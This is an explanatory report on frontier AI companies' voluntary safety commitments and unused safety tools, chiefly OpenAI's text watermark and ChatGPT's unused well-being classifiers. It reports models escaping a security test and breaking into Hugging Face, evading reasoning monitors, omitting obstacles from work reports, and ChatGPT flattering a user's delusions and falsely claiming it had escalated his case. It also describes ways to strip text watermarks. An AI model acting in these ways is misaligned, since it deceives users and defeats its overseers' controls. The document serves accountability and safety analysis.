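# Unused safety tools and voluntary safety commitments at frontier AI companies

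## The companies, their safety tools and their promises

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the best known. They build safety tools, which are working techniques for detecting, preventing or limiting harm from a model. Since 2023 they have also made voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required at the time. In several documented cases, a company did not apply a tool it had where the risk arose, or it changed a promise, missed it or kept only part of it. A common explanation is competitive pressure, meaning that a company expects to lose users, revenue, funding or its technical lead if it takes a precaution its rivals do not take. That explanation also has to account for the fact that some of the same companies delayed models and paused training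 in 2026.

### How the companies earn money

Google and Meta can pay for AI with money from their older businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, depend on revenue from their models and money from investors. Both sell subscriptions to individuals and access to their models to businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that business customers now bring in most of the company's revenue, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI has also sold advertising inside ChatGPT since February 2026.

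Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion, but that figure is less certain because it comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, a figure relayed by iXBT, so the company spent a little over two dollars for each dollar it earned. The revenue comparison is somewhat skewed in Anthropic's favor, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Anthropic was the smaller of the two until this year. It listed its shares in November, while OpenAI has put off its own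 listing until 2027 and is raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both companies are being watched by investors, and each is close enough to the other to take its customers.

AI companies release new models in quick succession. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, interpret Anthropic's release as an attempt to keep pace, and note that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to slow the release of new capabilities. By November, OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The commentator Zvi reviewed their safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

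### The stages of a model's life

A company trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It does this first on large amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the company's software rewards success. During or after training, the company tests the model internally, with staff and invited outsiders probing what it can do and how it misbehaves. Employees then use the model internally for real tasks, such as writing the company's code. At public release, customers get access through an app or through a connection to their own software.

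The order varies. Testing can happen during training and again after release, and employees may use a model for months before any customer does. Some models never go on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an "internal-only research model", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

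This matters because most tools and promises cover only some of the stages. For example, a filter on customers' conversations does nothing during a laboratory test, and a promise to test every public release doesn't cover a model that the company keeps for itself. When OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in October 2026, it listed training, evaluations, internal use and part of external use as separate areas of coverage, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI in *OpenAI* (2026). Monitoring has to be installed separately in each area, so a company can have a good monitor in one and none in another.

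### The kinds of safety tool

A classifier is a program that labels a message or a conversation, for example as showing signs of self-harm. The company decides whether the label leads to a blocked reply, a warning, human review or no action.

A monitor reviews what a model does, and sometimes the reasoning it writes out, and alerts people to problems. Large monitors often contain classifiers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, starting with classifiers that need little compute and read the model's internal activity. A second model then examines whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of what they let through, according to Diario TI. Monitors can become less effective as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

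A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company places in generated text, images or sound so that a detector can recognise where the content came from. People are not supposed to notice it.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give someone real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do, since a weak attempt would make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that no company can test every situation. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI studied models that often reason about the purpose of a test, it found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, although the models that did better in the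 tests still tended to do better in real use.

A system card (some companies write "model card") is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It is a disclosure and doesn't itself prevent harm, but it is usually where outsiders first see the test results. In the card for GPT-6.2, which Zvi quotes at length, OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale. It also reported that the models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules, which it says it tried to correct, and that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These admissions are useful, but the company still chooses most of the tests and writes up the results itself.

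### The White House commitments, July 2023

Seven companies made the first large set of shared promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. Test models by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming, with both their own staff and outside experts. The risks to cover included biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
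2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models against outside attackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks or records of origin.
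6. Publish reports on significant new models, with their capabilities, limitations, safety tests and suitable and unsuitable uses.
7. Prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop and deploy frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

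The wording of the commitments considerably limits what they cover. Where a commitment in the July version mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, those items did not apply to the best model of a company slightly behind the leader. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead compared models with the company's own most advanced model. The duty to report and the detailed testing duty applied to "all major public releases", so neither covered models kept for internal use. The fifth item covers only sound and images, so the companies did not promise the White House a watermark for text.

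The commitments are also vague. Wang and colleagues found that the text gave no clear test of whether a company had done enough, and that the White House set up no mechanism for checking. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the companies' safety work, said in Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a bounty programme that excludes many of the problems with models "arguably complies". It is hard to break such a vague promise or to prove that a company has kept it. The companies did say that they meant the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

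### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The next set of commitments was more demanding on paper. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed up with the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which brought in developers from China, the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

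The signatories reaffirmed most of the White House list as current best practice and added a deadline. Each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text itself, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)

, has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments call outcomes.

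The first five paragraphs concern risk. Companies promise to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, say what they will do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in their ability to do all this. The remaining three paragraphs concern accountability. Companies promise to assign roles and enough resources, be open about how they carry out the promises, and explain what part outsiders play.

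In the fourth paragraph of the Seoul text, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This is the strongest commitment in the document, but the company sets the thresholds itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". The Seoul text also covers models that match the most advanced ones, while the first White House text covered only models that surpassed them. It does not mention internal use separately. A company may change its approach if it tells the public and gives its reasons.

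### The companies' own frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three companies published one before the Seoul summit: Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the summit. The Seoul commitments therefore extended to other companies a practice the leading ones had already adopted. Anna Makanju of OpenAI made roughly this point in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

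The frameworks are conditional promises. The company names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, sets a level at which it becomes dangerous, and tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company must add stronger safeguards, and if those fall short, it must halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that all three policies follow this structure, with tests during training, before deployment and afterwards, tighter protection of the weights, safeguards against misuse, and conditions for halting development and deployment.

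The three were much weaker on outside oversight. METR found that the companies expressed an intention to explore it. So the company that stands to lose revenue from a halt also runs the tests, judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and can rewrite the policy.

### Four standings of evidence

Few people outside these companies can watch a training run or read a monitor's alerts, so how much to trust a claim depends heavily on who made it and how they know. The evidence consists of company admissions, measurements by outsiders, press reports, and allegations made in court or by current or former staff.

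In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stated that its models were operating "under reduced safeguards", and in October it acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been active in the tests where the incident began, according to Diario TI. A company has little reason to invent its own failings, so these admissions are strong evidence for what they concede. Favourable claims in the same announcement are weaker evidence. OpenAI said that its present monitors would have caught the agents early, but it based this on its own reconstruction, and no independent check has been published.

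Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Anyone can inspect the method. But a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public documentation, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures.

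One example of a press report is the Washington Post's account, relayed by Transformer, that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, into a single week. Reporters can uncover facts that a company would rather not publish, but readers often cannot check the source, and the details can be wrong. For example, the press had put OpenAI's annualised revenue about $20 billion too high before *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion.

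The Post also reported an OpenAI whistleblower's allegation that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. An insider may know more than any outside researcher, but may also have a grievance or have seen only part of the work. A claim in a lawsuit is also an allegation until a court makes a finding, the company concedes the point or documents confirm it.

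## What counts as an unused safety tool: the case of OpenAI's text watermark

A company can have good reasons for leaving a safety tool on the shelf. The tool may be unfinished or too inaccurate, or it may hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Sometimes the company is already using it and hasn't said so. Calling a tool "unused" is only a fair criticism if five conditions hold:

1. The tool existed. The company had a version it could switch on in a product, and not just a prototype.
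2. It worked to a known degree. The company had measured how much the tool caught and how often it raised a false alarm, and the results were good enough to act on.
3. It fitted the risk. The tool addressed the harm in question, and people could not defeat it so easily that it would have made no difference.
4. Its cost was bearable. The tool did not badly slow or spoil the product, and its side effects were smaller than the harm it prevented.
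5. The company did not apply it where the risk arose, either openly or in secret.

Cost is the hardest of these to judge, because losing customers is also a cost. Customers might leave because the tool makes the product worse, which counts against the tool, or only because a rival skips the same precaution, which is competitive pressure. Treating that pressure as an unbearable cost would excuse every case. A fairer test is whether the company could have borne the cost if its rivals had borne it too.

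In January 2023, OpenAI launched a classifier to help teachers recognise AI-written text (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023). The company withdrew it seven months later because it missed too much AI text and wrongly flagged human writing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. Dropping a tool for those reasons is not neglect, so the classifier does not count as an unused safety tool. OpenAI's text watermark is a harder case, and judging it requires some understanding of how such watermarks work.

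### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes where the randomness comes from:

1. The company chooses a secret key.
2. At each position, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to compute a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers.
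3. The software picks the next token using both the model's probabilities and these numbers.
4. Later, a detector that has the key recomputes the number for each token in a passage and adds up the evidence. It needs neither the model nor the user's original question.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players find the moves as unpredictable as if they had rolled a die, but someone who knows pi can check the record of the game and see that the moves came from its digits.

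Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022. Suppose the model gives a token the probability p, and the key and preceding tokens give it the number r. The software computes

r^(1/p)

for every candidate and picks the token with the largest result. The exponent is a handicap for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% has its number raised to the power of 100, so it wins only when that number is extremely close to 1. To check a passage, the detector takes the number r of each token that actually appears and computes the sum of

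−ln(1 − r).

A token whose number is near 1 adds a lot to this sum, and the scheme favours such tokens.

Take a model with a vocabulary of two words. After "today the weather is", it gives "warm" a probability of 0.75 and "cool" a probability of 0.25. The exponents are then 4/3 for "warm" and 4 for "cool". If the same choice comes up three times with different preceding words, the key might produce these numbers:

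| Choice | r for "warm" | r for "cool" | "warm" after the exponent | "cool" after the exponent | Word picked | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.66 | cool | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.06 | warm | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.24 | warm | 0.51 |

In the last row, "warm" wins with the lower number because the model gave it a higher probability. Over many choices, this adjustment preserves the model's original probabilities exactly. For any value x between 0 and 1, the result for "warm" falls below x with probability x^0.75, and the result for "cool" has density 0.25 · x^(−0.75) at x. The product is always 0.25, so "cool" wins a quarter of the time, just as it would without a watermark. This supports Srinivasan's (2024) claim in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that OpenAI's approach loses no quality in principle. Researchers at the University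 of Maryland studied a simpler method that can make the text slightly worse because it makes the model favour certain words.

The three rows add up to 4.42. Someone writing without the key would pick words whose numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each word would add 1 on average, for a total of about 3. Three words are too few to tell marked text from unmarked, but the gap between their scores grows with length. Over 100 such choices, unmarked text scores about 100 and marked text about 142. A detector that flags any text scoring at least 125 would wrongly flag around 1 unmarked text in 100 and catch more than nine in ten marked ones. With only 25 choices and the same rate of false alarms, it would catch roughly a third of marked texts.

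The arithmetic also explains the watermark's main weaknesses. When the model is certain of the next word, the watermark can't influence the choice and the word adds no evidence, so calculations, quotations and most code carry little of it. The numbers also depend on the preceding tokens, so changing one word can spoil the evidence at several positions after it, as Xiang Li, who later helped design a watermark for OpenAI, explained to Desmarais in *AI Text Watermarking*.

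### The tool that OpenAI had not released

On 4 August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable method for detecting text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the central passage. Staff had debated the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year, according to people familiar with the matter and internal documents seen by the newspaper. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one of those people said. According to an excerpt on OODA Loop, employees had wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

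OpenAI confirmed part of this the same day. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company wrote that it had developed a text watermarking method and was still considering it. The claim that the method was ready to launch comes from the newspaper's sources. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024), called it a method "we're developing", which suggests it was less finished than those sources claimed.

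OpenAI's text watermark was probably Aaronson's scheme or a close variant, but OpenAI did not name the scheme in its statement. The dates fit, since two years of debate before August 2024 would have begun around the time of his proposal. The reported tool also adjusted the choice of tokens without a noticeable loss of quality, as his scheme does, but so do several other watermarks.

The most quoted number from the report is 99.9%, which comes from OpenAI's internal documents. Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns* describes the watermark as 99.9% effective "for substantial AI-generated text", which probably means that the detector recognised 99.9% of long ChatGPT passages. BGR reported this as "99.9% accuracy", a stronger claim, because accuracy also depends on how often the detector flags human writing. A program that labelled every text as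 ChatGPT's would recognise all of ChatGPT's output, but it would also flag all human writing. The accounts of the report don't give the length of the passages, the number tested or the rate of false alarms.

### The two surveys

OpenAI ran two surveys in April 2023, several months before the tool was reportedly ready. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Journal's description of both. People worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations, and almost three in ten expected to use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't".

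Other outlets dropped the end of that sentence or changed its meaning. Tom's Hardware wrote that 30% would likely switch to a rival, and BGR wrote that about a third would stop using the chatbot. The Journal's own opening said only that nearly a third of loyal users would be turned off by the technology. Using a product less is much milder than abandoning it, and a survey about watermarks in general would mostly measure whether people like them.

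The fuller wording matters because it mentions a rival without a watermark. If the Journal described the question correctly, OpenAI asked its users what they would do if it took a precaution that a competitor did not, and learned that it should expect to lose some of their business. That is direct evidence that the company faced competitive pressure and knew about it.

The survey is weaker evidence of how much pressure there was, because people often say they will leave a service and then stay. OpenAI also does not appear to have asked how users would react if every chatbot had a watermark. Without that comparison, nobody can separate users' dislike of watermarks from the appeal of a rival without them. The survey shows that OpenAI was considering the commercial risk, but it does not establish why OpenAI held the tool back.

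### OpenAI's reasons

In its public explanation in August 2024, the company gave three technical or social objections to the watermark but did not mention losing users. It also said that it had put image, video and audio tools first because people widely considered those media riskier.

The objection that has held up best is that people can remove the watermark. OpenAI wrote that its method survived local changes such as paraphrasing but not a translation or a rewrite by another model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then delete it. This works because the software computes its numbers from preceding tokens, including the special characters. After the user deletes those characters, the detector computes different numbers and finds no pattern.

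Later evidence makes text watermarks look easier to evade by rewording than OpenAI suggested in 2024. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company tested its 2026 watermark, textGrain, on passages of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25%, which a student could do with a thesaurus, cut it to 17%.

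But a student who pastes an essay straight from ChatGPT would not have spent the half hour. Srinivasan argues that the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI text from popular models stays detectable, and accepts that watermarks are of little use in high-stakes settings. OpenAI accepted a similar limitation for images. In the same post that it updated to explain the problems with text, it described attaching signed records of origin to its images and acknowledged that people can remove them. Easy removal limits the watermark's uses, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI released a removable mark for images and not for text.

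In Willison's better version of the argument, a determined cheat can use another company's model, so a watermark on ChatGPT alone would achieve little and would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. That was a sensible point in 2024, but it concerns coordination between companies, because the watermark becomes more useful with each rival that adopts one.

OpenAI wrote that the watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English writers. The detector would correctly identify that they had used ChatGPT, but a teacher or employer might wrongly treat that as cheating. Tom's Hardware summarised this concern as a possible bias against these writers, which sounds as though the detector would mistake their own writing for a machine's. Programs that judge a text by its style may do that, but a detector with a key has no such tendency because its calculations don't depend on how fluent the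 writer is.

A text watermark could well affect some groups of users more than others. A person who writes an essay in Polish and has a chatbot translate it ends up with text in which the model chose every word, and Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry a watermark. Light proofreading leaves much less of a trace. OpenAI said that its research pointed to unequal effects but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem is. The problem mostly concerns who should have the detector and what they should conclude from a positive result. OpenAI could have marked the text and restricted the detector, as it decided to do in 2026.

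OpenAI also cited the number of false alarms as a concern, and that number does grow with use. OpenAI's detector in 2026 is designed to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, so a million honest essays would produce 10,000 false accusations. Srinivasan doubts that a 1% rate is low enough for education. The company can reduce false alarms by raising the detection threshold, but more watermarked text will then go undetected. This is a reasonable choice for long essays but a poor one for short answers.

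In 2024 OpenAI preferred metadata as an alternative to the watermark. Metadata here means a signed note attached to a file, which produces no false positives. But chatbot users mostly copy and paste plain text, which leaves the note behind. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found that signed metadata works only in richer file formats and is easy to remove. If a mark survives heavy editing, someone can rewrite the marked text to say something vile and the mark will still point to the company. No available method avoids both problems, so waiting for a better one could have taken a very long time.

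### Google's watermark, which users did get

Google has watermarked text from the consumer versions of Gemini, its chatbot, since 2024. Its watermark, SynthID-Text, is the same kind as Aaronson's but picks the next token differently. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament in which numbers computed from the key decide each match.

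Google published its watermarking method in *Nature* and tested it on nearly twenty million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Some Gemini users received marked answers and others unmarked ones, and Google found no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Google has since released the code, so other developers can use the watermark and try to break it.

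This is good evidence that a text watermark doesn't have to make a large commercial product worse. It doesn't settle the question OpenAI asked its users, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measure whether people like an answer and are weak evidence of whether they would leave a chatbot they knew was watermarking their essays. Google could also take the risk more easily, since its older businesses pay for much of its AI. The live test measured quality, so it doesn't show how many cheats or spammers the detector would catch.

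Text watermarks have known technical limits. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, acknowledges that detection works poorly on short or factual passages and fails after a complete rewrite. A detector also recognises only text marked with its own key, so a negative result for Claude doesn't show whether a person or another company's model wrote the passage.

Users complained after Anthropic announced its watermarking plans in August 2026. *Watermarks Without Verification* sorts their complaints into four claims: that the watermark would lower quality, that it would secretly identify users, that it would be useless because anyone could remove it, and that users couldn't escape it because it was impossible to remove. The last two claims contradict each other. OpenAI's fear of annoying its users had some basis, although complaints don't show how many customers leave.

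### Applying the five conditions

OpenAI admitted that the watermark existed. It is less certain that the tool was ready, but the newspaper had documents as well as unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not deny in its reply that it could have launched the tool. "Pressing a button" was surely an exaggeration, because OpenAI would still have had to decide who could use the detector and what a positive result meant. But those are decisions about how to launch a working tool, and a company can postpone them indefinitely.

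The watermark worked, though only OpenAI knew how well. The company called the method "highly accurate" and had an internal figure for long passages. No outsider has published a test of the 2024 version, so the only evidence for this condition is the company's word, though OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the quality of a tool it was declining to release.

The watermark was well suited to detecting when a student or employee passes off a long, barely edited ChatGPT text as their own, but not to countering an organised disinformation campaign, since the people behind one would rewrite the text or use a model without a watermark.

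Reasonable people can disagree about how serious the watermark's drawbacks were. Google's test suggests that the loss of quality would have been negligible. False accusations and unfair treatment of non-native writers were real dangers, but OpenAI could have reduced them with a strict threshold, a minimum text length and restricted access to the detector. The remaining drawback was the expected loss of users to a rival that did not mark its text, which by the standard above does not excuse OpenAI. The company started marking text in 2026, when the EU's AI Act required it to do so and its main competitors had signed the same code of practice. It could bear the drawbacks then, but that does not prove it could have borne them alone in 2023.

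As far as anyone can tell, OpenAI also did not apply the watermark. In August 2024 it said it was still considering the method, and in August 2026 it listed marks for images and audio on a help page and described marking text as a goal. Readers can't see a good watermark, so only OpenAI could say for certain that it never secretly marked ChatGPT's text.

From about mid-2023, the watermark was an unused tool for one fairly narrow risk, the undisclosed use of ChatGPT in long, lightly edited texts. The White House commitment on marking AI content left out text, so OpenAI didn't break a promise by not releasing the watermark. Competitive pressure was probably part of the reason it wasn't released, and the survey is unusually direct evidence of this, but the public record can't show whether OpenAI would have released it without that pressure.

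### What OpenAI marks in late 2026

OpenAI has attached signed metadata to images since 2024, under an industry standard called C2PA, and in May 2026 it added an invisible watermark using Google's SynthID technology, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The watermark can survive a screenshot, which strips the metadata. Audio has also carried a SynthID watermark since July. Anyone can upload an image or a sound file to a public tool that checks for these signals, but failing to find them is inconclusive.

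OpenAI came to text last and treated it most cautiously. It announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) warned that text watermarking was still an early technology with significant limitations. The watermark is on by default only for eligible users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, in the European Union. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that developers elsewhere can switch it on for certain models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, so teachers can't use it to check essays.

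TextGrain tries to fix a side effect of Aaronson's scheme. Because the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word in that scheme, a model can give the same answer each time someone asks the same question. TextGrain restores some of the variety and lets developers set how much of the model's unpredictability the watermark may use up. The detector still adds up −ln(1 − r) (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026), but the extra randomness weakens the evidence. In OpenAI's tests, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages.

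OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The technical report came without code and left out two of the settings, so *TextSeal2* (2026) had to rebuild the method from the report's description and warns that its version may differ from OpenAI's. The company plans to release the technology as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. In November, two of the outside researchers with access to the detector told Desmarais that they had only just received it and had not begun testing.

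Anthropic is marking Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI can limit its watermark by region and has done so, and ChatGPT's text is still unmarked by default outside the EU. Two of its largest competitors now mark their text, so in most of the world OpenAI is in the position of the rival without a watermark that the 2023 survey question assumed.

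## Consumer chatbots: safeguards that existed but did not act

Safeguards for a chatbot's users are harder to judge than OpenAI's watermark because they can be partly in use. A company may build a detector for research but never connect it to the product, in which case it needs engineers to connect it. It may run a detector on live conversations but do too little about the alarms, in which case it needs staff and rules about how they must respond. Or it may decide against an ordinary protection, such as a switch that lets parents turn the chatbot off.

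### The Allan Brooks conversation

In 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger. He was paranoid for around three weeks before Google's Gemini chatbot helped him break free of the delusion, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

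Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI after four years, studied the transcript with Brooks's permission. He applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who had used the company's own tools would have seen the warning signs.

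Brooks also demanded that ChatGPT report its own behaviour. It wrote that it had escalated the conversation and that OpenAI's staff would review it, but it had no ability to escalate conversations. Adler found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added this ability, and the company confirmed that it hadn't. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. Most of the replies were generic, and some offered advice on personalisation settings.

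OpenAI had a direct report of the problem and did not need a classifier to learn of it. An automated flag would have helped little if it had gone to the same support staff.

### What the classifiers measure

Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers about a conversation. The questions include whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name, whether it claimed to be sentient, and whether the user was seeking emotional support. The model reads a message and some of the preceding conversation, then answers yes, no or unsure.

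*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of classifiers. The first set has 25. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence, and the other 20 check for narrower signs only if a related theme has turned up. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content. The second set has 53 classifiers and no such filter. OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers and worked with MIT researchers on surveys and a controlled trial.

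OpenAI ran the first set of tools on more than 3 million real conversations, without anyone reading the chats. But it did so to produce statistics about groups of users, and a positive result didn't change how ChatGPT treated that user. It ran the second set only on conversations from the trial. Adler's measures of agreement and uniqueness probably come from the second set, because the first is mainly about companionship and dependence.

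For his test, Adler chose a transcript that he already knew had gone badly, and even a mediocre detector can look good on such a case. The published results also include no ordinary conversations for comparison, and ChatGPT presumably agrees with most users in harmless chats too, such as those about planning a holiday. The 85% rate of "unwavering agreement" would be a poor warning sign if the rate in ordinary long chats were 70%, but an excellent one if it were 10%.

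Long conversations cause a further problem. In parts of their study, Phang and colleagues counted a whole conversation as positive if the classifier flagged any message in it. With a 1% chance of error on each message, a harmless conversation of 300 messages would have a 95% chance of being flagged. The researchers tested a correction. For a conversation of N messages, of which the classifier flags m, they computed the chance that a random sample of K messages contains at least one flagged message:

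1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a conversation of 200 messages and a sample of 10, two stray flags give a score of about 0.10, while the simpler rule would give 1. If the classifier flags 170 of the 200 messages, the score is practically 1 under both rules. Adler reported the share of messages flagged, which also avoids the problem, so the length of Brooks's conversation can't explain the result.

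Adler also did not prove that OpenAI wasn't using the classifiers. Landymore wrote that the company seemed not to be using them, or at least hadn't said that it was. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but he had left OpenAI before Brooks's ordeal. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. The quoted reply does not mention the classifiers.

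Judged by the five conditions for an unused tool, the classifiers existed and fitted the risk reasonably well, but their accuracy is the weak point. Phang and colleagues offered them as a source of descriptive statistics and warned that they could misjudge individual conversations. Running dozens of questions on every message from hundreds of millions of people would be expensive, but OpenAI could have started with the few thousand longest conversations. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and Brooks averaged about ten hours a day. The classifiers were therefore probably an unused tool, at least for the heaviest users.

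### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company had a detector running all along and didn't act on what it found, whereas Adler complained that OpenAI hadn't connected one.

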